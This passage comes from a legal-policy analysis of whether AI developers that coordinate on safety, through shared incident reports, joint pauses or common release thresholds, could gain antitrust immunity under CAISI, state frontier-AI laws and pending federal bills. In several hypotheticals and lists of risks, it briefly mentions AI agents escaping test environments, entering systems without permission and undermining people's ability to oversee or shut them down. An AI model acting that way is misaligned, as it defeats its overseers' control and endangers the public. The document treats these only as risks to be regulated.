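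AI developers would struggle to find a similar command in Europe. If the Commission told a company to withdraw a model from the European market, the company could comply without its rivals' agreement and keep selling the model in the United States. The EU AI Act also leaves European competition law in force, so a pact to slow development might be illegal in both Europe and the United States.

### Pooling incident reports through CAISI

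Suppose five developers agree to report to CAISI whenever an AI agent breaks out of a test environment or enters a system without permission. CAISI removes the company's name and passes the technical details and the fix to the other four. Subscribers later sue, claiming the exchange helped the companies coordinate their releases.

The developers would struggle to show that CAISI has authority over the exchange. CAISI can run it because the companies consent, and its duties include helping industry improve security. But it cannot require a report, limit what the companies say to each other, or punish a company that misuses the information. The developers have better evidence that CAISI has exercised authority. It has published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents in AI training and evaluation, and a judge who counted advice as supervision might find this factor partly met.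 Security is also central to CAISI's work, but a Commerce Secretary made it so, and no statute designates that area for regulation.

The parties would argue most about conflict. The developers would say that a jury could mistake a useful safety report for a signal about release dates, and that fear of this would make companies report less. The worry is reasonable and resembles the one that persuaded the Court in *Credit Suisse*. But the Court there was protecting legally binding lines that the SEC had drawn between permitted and forbidden conversations. Because CAISI has drawn no such lines, a jury's mistake would make a voluntary programme less attractive without upsetting a regulator's decision. The developers could still cite the footnote in *National Gerimedical* about cooperation that an agency had expressly advocated, but they have no planning statute like the one in that case.

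A court would probably deny immunity, but the developers would probably still win under the rule of reason, as long as the reports stayed technical. Using CAISI as a go-between makes the exchange safer because its staff can delete release dates and other commercial details before passing the reports on. If CAISI passed on those details, its involvement would not remove the antitrust risk.

Reports about cyber threats might also qualify for the express exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Developers would first have to check that the Act is in force, because it lapsed in autumn 2025 and Congress then revived it only briefly.

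The task force's planned warning system could change the antitrust analysis if Congress made reporting compulsory. Each developer would then report because the law required it, and the reporting would involve no agreement among developers. If the companies separately decided to share the same reports among themselves, that decision would still need its own justification.

### A coordinated pause that officials welcome

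Suppose CAISI tests a new model and finds that it can shut down an electricity grid's control systems. Four developers sign an agreement not to train anything more capable for six months. The leaders of the task force praise them on television, and CAISI's director says the pause will give his staff time to finish their tests. Subscribers sue under Section 1. The present administration is unlikely to endorse such a pause, since it dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360, but a later administration might.

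None of the officials in this example could have approved the pause, changed its length or ended it. CAISI could only report its findings. The NSA's director could designate the model as a covered frontier model, but the developer would then face only a voluntary review. Commerce could restrict the model's export. Only the FTC has authority over the agreement, and only to challenge it. The developers would therefore lose even under the active-review standard that Kling favours, which requires a regulator with jurisdiction over the conduct.

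The other factors would not help them. Praise on television is not a use of regulatory power, and it is weaker than the written request that the oil companies had in *Socony-Vacuum*. A judge who ended the pause might disappoint officials but would not contradict any order or rule. The judge could even cite Order 14409, which describes the administration as refusing to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation. No federal statute puts any agency in charge of the pace of AI development, so the pause would not fall within a core area of regulation.

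The developers would have to defend the agreement on its merits, with a serious risk that the court would condemn it under the per se rule. The officials' statements might help the plaintiffs by confirming that the companies had made a joint commitment. Commerce could restrict exports of the dangerous model, but that would not cover a halt to training. An agreement under section 708 would give the developers a defence if the Attorney General could make the necessary finding and the courts accepted that a pause helps provide for national defence.

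### The bodies against the four factors

The table applies the factors to an agreement between developers, such as the pause.

| Body | Authority over the agreement | Use of that authority | Conflict with antitrust law | Core area of regulation | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None: it tests and advises by consent | None, despite more than 40 evaluations of models | None: it makes no binding decisions | None: no statute defines one | No immunity |
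| Agencies acting under Order 14409 | None: the framework is voluntary | None | None: the order requires compliance with existing law | None: an order cannot stand in for a statute | No immunity |
| Super Intelligence Force | None: it coordinates policy | None: warnings to companies, but no rules | None | None | No immunity |
| Commerce (export controls) | None over domestic development; binding power over exports | Yes for exports, as in the June 2026 letter | Only if a court punished a company for obeying a licensing decision | Exports, which do not include the pace of development | No immunity |
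| FTC | Yes, as an antitrust enforcer | Possible, by challenging the agreement | None: it applies much the same standard as a court | Competition and consumer protection | No immunity |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | None | Factors do not apply to foreign bodies | Factors do not apply to foreign bodies | No immunity, and no compulsion defence |
| EU AI Office | None over the agreement; the Commission can restrict individual models in Europe | None over the agreement | Factors do not apply to foreign bodies | Factors do not apply to foreign bodies | No immunity; a compulsion defence only for conduct that EU law requires |

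## Whether any state AI law meets the Midcal test

States can pass binding AI laws, and a state could protect an agreement between developers from federal antitrust law by approving it. The protection applies only if the state has clearly articulated a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the agreement, the two conditions of the *Midcal* test. California, New York and Illinois have passed oversight laws for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI. None of the three laws meets either condition.

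### What the three laws require

The three laws share much of their wording. They cover companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. All three aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

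California's governor signed the first of these laws in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what thresholds it uses and how it reduces the risks it finds. The company chooses the thresholds itself. It must follow its framework but can rewrite it, as long as it publishes any important change and the reason for it within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and regularly report risks from its internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply if a company breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident.

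New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of the duties in California's law and has an office in the Department of Financial Services administer them. Large developers must file a statement with this office and pay a share of its costs. The office can make rules to carry out the act.

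Illinois followed on 6 July with the first requirement for annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the developer has published a proper framework and followed it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
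| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
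| Filing needed to operate in the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |

Connecticut also passed a law on frontier developers in 2026. According to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, it requires developers to protect whistleblowers and large developers to set up internal reporting systems. These duties concern how a company treats its own employees, so they have even less to do with agreements between rivals.

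### Duties on each company

All these duties fall on developers individually. If four developers publish frameworks because SB 53 requires them to, they have made no agreement and, like the landlords in *Fisher v. Berkeley*, need no immunity. But if the four agree beforehand to put the same release threshold in every framework, SB 53 did not require that agreement, and Section 1 applies to it.

The statutes' reference to "industry-consensus best practices" is not enough to count as clear articulation, although developers could cite it. Each framework must describe how the company approaches those practices, so the legislature seems to have expected the industry to reach some consensus. But in *Phoebe Putney*, the Supreme Court required the loss of competition to be the ordinary result of the power the state had granted. Companies can develop best practices through open technical standards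 without promising each other to hold back a product, and the statutes let each company decide how far to adopt them. The California Legislature also found that greater transparency can advance competition, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of displacing it.

The New York and Illinois laws define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". This definition only helps determine who has to obey the law and doesn't give anyone permission to cooperate. A group that trains a model together has the same duties as a single company.

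Each of the three laws also has a savings clause, under which its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". In *Credit Suisse*, similarly general clauses in the securities statutes did not preserve antitrust suits. The AI laws' clauses should count for more, because developers would have to show that the state clearly chose to displace competition, and leaving existing remedies in place is some evidence that it did not.

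AEI defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That may be good policy, but a transparency law leaves companies free to compete over when they release a model and how capable it is. The programmes that have received state-action immunity, such as California's raisin programme, removed that kind of choice.

### What state officials can review

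SB 53 could enforce a private agreement. If four developers secretly agreed on a threshold and each wrote it into its framework, the attorney general could sue any of them for a penalty if it broke its framework by releasing a model above the threshold. California enforced wine prices in much the same way in *Midcal*, without reviewing them, and that did not create immunity. The developers' claim to immunity would be weaker, since any of them could rewrite its framework without the state's approval.

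The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass them to other parts of government, but SB 53 gives it no power to approve or reject a framework. In this respect the office resembles the Oregon health agency in *Patrick v. Burget*.

New York's office has more authority. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement mainly gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the act does not allow the office to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the minimum revenue that makes a developer "large".

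The office's rulemaking power is more promising for developers. The New York State Senate's text lets it consider further reporting on "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". The comma makes the phrase ambiguous, but it might cover plans for developers to share information after an incident. If the office required such plans, it would know how the companies were cooperating, but it could not approve the plans or order changes to them. It also could not fill the gap in the statute by announcing a policy of its own, because the Supreme Court said in *Southern Motor Carriers* that state agencies acting alone cannot immunise private restraints of trade.

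The same department reviews many insurance premiums under New York's insurance law and can reject some of them. The legislature therefore knows how to give the department power over companies' commercial decisions, but did not do so for AI.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer pays a private firm to audit its practices, and the firm examines them more closely than any official does. The auditor only reports on compliance and recommends improvements, and the emergency management agency and the attorney general receive a redacted copy of its report. If one firm audited several developers, it might notice that they had all adopted the same threshold, but neither the firm nor the officials could approve the arrangement.

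### State-approved private verifiers

Some legislators want states to approve private organisations that assess AI models, as California's SB 813 proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early draft that gave a developer civil immunity for harm caused by a model if a private regulator designated by the attorney general had certified the model. A later draft replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The presumption applied to claims for injury and property damage, so it would not have been a defence to an antitrust suit.

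The governor signed a much narrower bill on 9 September 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to use these organizations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the scheme is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

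SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from rival AI companies to advise on standards and criteria. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine should protect the engineers' joint advice to the agency, but it would not protect a side agreement to delay their companies' next models, even if they made it during a break in an official meeting.

Other states are at an earlier stage. Connecticut enacted a pilot programme for independent verification, according to UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026). The programme is limited to five approved organisations, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Virginia has only ordered a feasibility study of a verification scheme, through an act in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026).

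### A verifier that sets a common release threshold

Suppose in 2029 California has designated a private verifier with a board of nine, four of whom work for frontier AI developers. New standards need six votes. The board decides that no model should be released if it succeeds in more than two of 20 simulated attacks on an electricity grid, and five developers sign contracts with the verifier to respect this limit. One developer's model succeeds in five attacks, so the developer delays its release for six months. Subscribers sue all five developers under Section 1.

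The agency might not have designated this verifier. SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether a verifier is free from the control of the companies it assesses, and this verifier's five outside members cannot adopt a standard without a developer's employee. Illinois would also bar a developer from using this verifier for its annual audit if either had a financial interest in the other.

Even if the agency designated it, the developers would fail the clear-articulation condition. SB 813 recognises verifiers as experts in assessing risk, but it does not authorise them to decide which models competitors can sell, nor does it authorise competitors to bind themselves to a verifier's decision.

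They would also fail the supervision condition. The verifier has to send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its methods, but nobody has to approve those methods. The agency could end the designation over a conflict of interest, but it could not change the limit from two attacks to three. The verifier could lose its designation and still keep the limit and the contracts, because SB 813 does not forbid auditors without a designation to assess AI models.

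Replacing the four employees would help the developers defend the agreement on its merits, since an independent board has less reason to protect them from competition. It would not provide immunity, because private parties need state supervision whoever sits on their boards. Turning the verifier into a state board would not remove the need for supervision while the four remained, because they could block any standard and so would probably be a controlling number of market participants under the FTC staff's reading of *Dental Examiners*.

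To protect the agreement, California would need a new statute and a different procedure:

1. **Authority to restrict releases.** The legislature would authorise designated verifiers to set common release limits for particular dangers, and developers to agree to follow them. It would have to make clear that these limits replace competition over when to release a model. A general instruction to promote AI safety would not be enough.
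2. **An independent official.** A state official with no stake in an AI company would receive each proposed limit and the evidence for it. Engineers from the industry could advise but could not make the decision.
3. **Review of the limit itself.** The official would examine whether two successful attacks out of 20 is a sensible limit, how long it might delay useful models and whether smaller developers could afford the tests. The official would need power to reject the limit or change it.
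4. **A decision before the limit takes effect.** The official would explain the decision in writing. A rule that approved proposals automatically after 30 days would repeat the mistake in *Ticor*.
5. **Review of individual results.** If the verifier failed a particular model, the official should be able to overturn that result too, since *Patrick* requires state power over the particular decision.

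This would be slow, and the state would have to employ people who can judge frontier tests for themselves. Even then, the immunity would cover only the approved limit and the way the verifier applied it. If the developers' employees also used board meetings to discuss prices or release dates, those discussions would have no immunity.

California could avoid most of these difficulties by setting the limit itself and using verifiers only to run the tests, because developers would then only be obeying the state.

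### Conduct outside the state

Even a well-designed state scheme might protect only part of a developer's business from antitrust liability. Developers release the same models nationwide, which is why Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three existing laws have effectively set a national compliance standard. But California's influence over national releases does not give it legal authority over all of them.

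Effects outside the state do not by themselves defeat immunity. In *Parker*, the Supreme Court upheld California's raisin programme even though more than 90 per cent of the raisins went to buyers outside the state. But that programme controlled raisins grown and handled in California. It is much less clear that California could authorise companies to keep a rival's model from customers in Ohio if the model was trained in Texas.

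Two Supreme Court decisions on state regulation of interstate commerce suggest how far a state AI law might reach. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), it struck down a Connecticut law that tied beer prices there to prices in neighbouring states, because the law in effect controlled sales in those states. California could therefore probably restrict which models companies sell to Californians, but courts would be more likely to strike down a rule that also kept those models out of other states.

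Antitrust immunity can be divided, as it was in *Southern Motor Carriers*. The state-action ruling covered the rates that trucking companies set together for trips within a state. For trips between states, the companies relied on an express exemption from Congress.

Most of the developers' liability could remain uncovered. In the earlier invented example, a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $15 each, for a total of $300 million. Suppose that 12 per cent of them live in California. If California's approval protected the developers only from claims by Californians, it would cover $36 million of the loss, and the remaining $264 million would become $792 million after trebling.

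State-action immunity also applies only to federal antitrust law, so it does not prevent another state from enforcing its own antitrust law. Ohio's attorney general could sue over a delay that hurt customers in Ohio, and California's approval would not bind an Ohio court.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override a state's AI law if it acts within its constitutional powers. If it overrode the statute behind a release limit, the developers would lose the basis for their immunity, at least for later conduct, and would have to promptly stop following the agreement. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

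The executive branch opposes much state regulation of AI. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* places the RAISE Act in the context of a December 2025 executive order on national AI policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but the Justice Department can challenge the statute in court. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that the department joined a lawsuit against one state's AI law and that a court paused enforcement before the law took effect. The state then replaced the law.

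A statute that let competitors jointly delay their models would probably attract more opposition than a reporting requirement, both from customers and from an administration that wants faster AI development. Developers would be taking a risk if they based a long-term safety agreement on such a statute, especially while Congress is considering bills that would preempt state AI laws.

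## Whether pending federal bills would create immunity

None of the main AI bills in Congress appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Most of the bills would regulate developers without mentioning antitrust law, so judges would have to decide whether to infer immunity from them. One, by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would create an explicit antitrust exemption covering some coordinated pauses.

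### Federal power over one developer at a time

The most detailed regulatory bill is H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, review incident reports and license private verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier to assess them at least every six months. The verifier could recommend corrections but not impose them. A House plan from November would let federal officials order corrections, but that power would not cover a pause unless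 officials could also apply it to agreements between companies.

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is in section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order for 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. A six-month stop would therefore take a provisional order, a final order and one renewal. A company that broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

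These powers would give developers a better argument for implied immunity than the powers of any existing federal body do. The Secretary would have authority over the development of frontier models, and catastrophic risk would be a core area of a federal statute. Developers could rely on the Second Circuit's short-selling decision to argue that a coordinated pause falls within that area and that the Secretary might someday order a similar pause.

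Developers that agreed among themselves to pause would probably still lose a claim of immunity. The Secretary could stop a model but could not approve, shorten, extend or end a private pause. The SEC had that kind of power over the commissions in *Gordon*. A court that struck down a private pause would also leave the Secretary free to order the same companies to stop, so its ruling would not contradict any federal decision. And section 8 requires an official to justify each stop in writing and reconsider it every few months, safeguards that a private pause would avoid.

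The U.S. House bill also expressly protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. A judge could conclude from this that Congress stated immunity in the text wherever it intended it. But the bill has no antitrust savings clause like the one that ruled out implied immunity in *Trinko*. It does not require officials to consider competition between developers. Its only passage about competition would have a congressional watchdog report every year on the market for verifiers.

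### The other regulatory proposals

Obernolte and Trahan had published a broader discussion draft in June. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035. The extension matters most for antitrust because it would preserve that Act's express antitrust exemption. The FRONTIER Act does not include the extension.

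Two other bills would make testing compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 18 September, would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release (Mills). The NSA would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a compulsory evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, with steep penalties for developers who did not comply (MeriTalk). In September, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

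A power to examine a model does not cover agreements between its developer and a rival. If the NSA found a model dangerous and four companies then agreed to pause, they would be responding to a federal finding, much as Blue Cross responded to the Kansas City planners in *National Gerimedical*. Unlike those planners, the NSA is a government agency and would have compulsory access, but it would not have decided anything about the agreement.

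Senators were also discussing a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care could create a real conflict with antitrust law if the Secretary told developers that reasonable care meant joining a common pause, but as long as each company can meet the duty alone, it can obey both laws.

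The Future of AI Innovation Act would establish CAISI in statute, but only to develop voluntary standards with industry (Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026)). That would answer the objection that Congress never created the centre, but it would not give the centre any power over agreements.

| Proposal | Who regulates | Binding powers | Agreements between developers | Duty to weigh competition | Antitrust savings clause |
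|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Framework rules, compulsory assessments, emergency orders | Not covered | None concerning developers | None |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Access to models before release | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | Evaluation before deployment | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Commerce | Demands for proof of care; blocking unsafe models | None reported | None reported | None reported |
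| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Orders to slow, suspend or shut down models | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI | None: voluntary standards | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Schiff–Banks bill | No regulator; the Justice Department receives notices | Injunctions | Express exemption | None | Keeps private suits over conduct outside the exemption |

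### What the Schiff–Banks bill would exempt

Schiff and Banks introduced their bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors of the House version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), include Obernolte and Trahan, the two main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. They apparently did not expect regulation alone to protect cooperation from antitrust liability. If Congress passed both bills, a court would probably hold developers to the conditions of the express exemption, as in *Socony-Vacuum*.

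The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about an AI security risk. It would also protect agreements to reduce such a risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, development or training of AI. The risks it covers are:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where this seriously threatens national security;
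- substantial help in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- weak security that creates such a risk or lets one of the four countries gain access.

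For either kind of cooperation, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Under the bill's definition of that phrase, other purposes could play only an insubstantial part. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit the use of that information for anything else. Before an agreed delay began, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

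*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by people who advised the bill's sponsors, gives examples of what companies might do with this protection. Several developers could agree to let the government examine their models for longer than the 30 days in Order 14409, so that none would lose customers by waiting. They could also agree to release a model only to trusted partners at first, to make it harder for Chinese companies to distil it. If only one company held back, Chinese companies could distil a comparable American model instead.

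The article also has better evidence of a chilling effect than the joint test by OpenAI and Anthropic provides. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation because of antitrust concerns. However, the Forum is the companies' own association, and distillation is a threat to their products. His testimony also does not show that antitrust law has prevented a pause.

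### A coordinated pause under the bill

Under the U.S. Senate bill, the four developers in the earlier electricity-grid example could send their notice on Monday and begin their six-month pause on Tuesday. They would not need the Justice Department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for the pause. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so subscribers might not learn about the pause from the government. Felstead's proposed protection for output restrictions, by contrast, would have required a transparent and time-limited process.

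The companies' difficulty would come at trial, because the exemption is an affirmative defence and a judge usually could not dismiss the case until they had proved their purpose. Subscribers would ask for internal messages about lost customers, computing costs and rivals' release dates. Amodei's argument that developers can coordinate without losing their commercial advantage would be an obvious exhibit. A jury might accept that keeping customers only made the pause tolerable, or it might decide that keeping them was a substantial purpose of the pause. Implied immunity is harder to obtain, but a judge can rule on it at the outset, as in *Credit Suisse*.

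A general agreement to slow down would be harder to defend than the grid pause, because the notice must name a specific risk. Developers worried about systems that build their own successors could cite the bill's provision on self-improvement, but they would have to explain how the slowdown reduced that risk. The bill would probably not help the defendants in *Buist*, because they gave no such notice and courts presume that a new statute does not change the legal effect of past conduct unless Congress says so.

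The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a pause if the companies failed to prove their safety purpose, or if the department showed that the pause was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for instance by giving a less careful Chinese developer time to take the lead. Harm to competition would not be sufficient grounds, so the exemption would still protect four companies that paused for two years with a sincere safety purpose, even if the pause greatly harmed their customers.

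The bill's text is also looser than its sponsors' description. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* from Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026), price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal. But the clause stating this covers only exchanges of information and assistance. For agreed delays, the main protection against such conduct is the purpose test. A court would probably not treat a price agreement as a "limit" on the use of AI, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the clause to agreed delays.

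### The defence bill

An earlier version gave enforcers more control. Representative Bob Latta, who later led the House bill, offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Like the July bill, it put the burden of proof on the companies, and it covered nearly the same risks. Its protection for delays applied to exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for reducing risk, with advance notice to both the Attorney General and the FTC. The July bill protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements", which more clearly covers a binding pause.

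Under the U.S. House amendment, developers would have lost the exemption if either enforcer determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". With Ferguson as chair, the FTC might well have used that power. The July bill removed both the FTC's role and the competition test, which gives developers more certainty but leaves their customers less protected.

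Gold reports that senators secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations. The exemption seems to have stalled in those negotiations. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so there is one more chance to attach an exemption before the separate bills lapse.

### Orders that make an agreement unnecessary

Congress could avoid the question of immunity by ordering each developer not to train models above a certain capability threshold. If four companies obeyed, their subscribers would have no agreement to challenge under Section 1, as in *Fisher v. Berkeley*. Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning such a bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause AI development (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

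The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies, case by case, to shut down a model in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

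The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work similarly. The U.S. House text would protect a developer that obeyed an emergency order from contradictory court orders. Only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., could issue a court order affecting the emergency order, so a judge hearing an antitrust case in California, for example, could not tell a developer to resume training that the Secretary had suspended.

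Antitrust law would still apply to anything the companies added, such as an agreement to keep waiting after an order had lapsed. It would also apply if Congress banned training above a "safe" threshold and left the developers to choose that threshold together. Under *Noerr-Pennington*, however, the companies could jointly ask the Secretary for the orders.

The case for orders is that a public official takes responsibility for the decision. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations asked the Senate to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). An order also binds a developer that would refuse to join a voluntary pause. The main argument against orders is that officials may know less than the developers and act too late. A threshold fixed in statute can also become too high, since better training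 methods can make a model dangerous with less computing power than Congress expected. A badly chosen order can stop useful work across the industry, with no company free to decide otherwise.

### The drafting choices

A regulatory statute could include a savings clause that names the antitrust laws. Subscribers and developers would then know that the new regulator did not confer immunity, and courts would not spend years on the four factors. But the regulator might come to rely on joint work that Congress had not anticipated, such as a shared incident-reporting system, and the clause would prevent a court from protecting it. Congress can reduce this problem by adding a narrow express exemption.

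Congress would also have to decide whether developers need permission for a joint pause or only need to give notice. Notice is faster, and Just Security points out that requests for the Justice Department's view often take months, which is too slow when a model has just shown a dangerous ability. But notice leaves the decision with companies that may profit from the pause, and the government would have to go to court to stop them. A compromise would let a pause begin on notice and end after 45 days, the FRONTIER Act's limit on provisional orders, unless an official approved it. That official would need enough staff to judge the danger and the power to shorten the pause.

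A duty to weigh competition would protect customers from needlessly long restrictions, but it could slow an urgent safety decision, and an official might give competition little weight. Adding the duty to the FRONTIER Act without a savings clause could also help developers defeat antitrust suits, which its supporters might not intend. In *Credit Suisse*, the Court counted the SEC's duty to consider competition in favour of immunity.

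Congress would also have to choose who bears the burden of proof. Companies know why they paused, so it is reasonable to make them prove their reasons. But a developer that acted honestly could still face years of litigation and treble damages if a jury doubted its motives, and its lawyers might advise against joining a pause. Congress could keep the burden on the companies but limit their liability to actual damages if they gave proper notice, as it already does for registered research ventures. Customers would still recover what they lost, but they would have less incentive to sue, and companies that used safety as a pretext would be less deterred.

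The bills also differ on state law. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act's single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules, while ARI and its allies want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed. The Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. California therefore could not require a verifier's approval before a release, though it could probably still run a voluntary scheme. The Act would leave generally applicable state laws in force, including antitrust laws, so a state attorney general could challenge a pause under state law even if a federal court had inferred immunity from the Sherman Act.

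The Schiff–Banks exemption would reach further, because it borrows the 2015 cybersecurity Act's definition of antitrust laws, which includes state antitrust laws consistent with federal ones. Developers need that protection to rely on the exemption nationwide, since one state's lawsuit could undo a pause that federal law allowed. But states would lose the power to protect their residents from a pause that the Justice Department had failed to examine.
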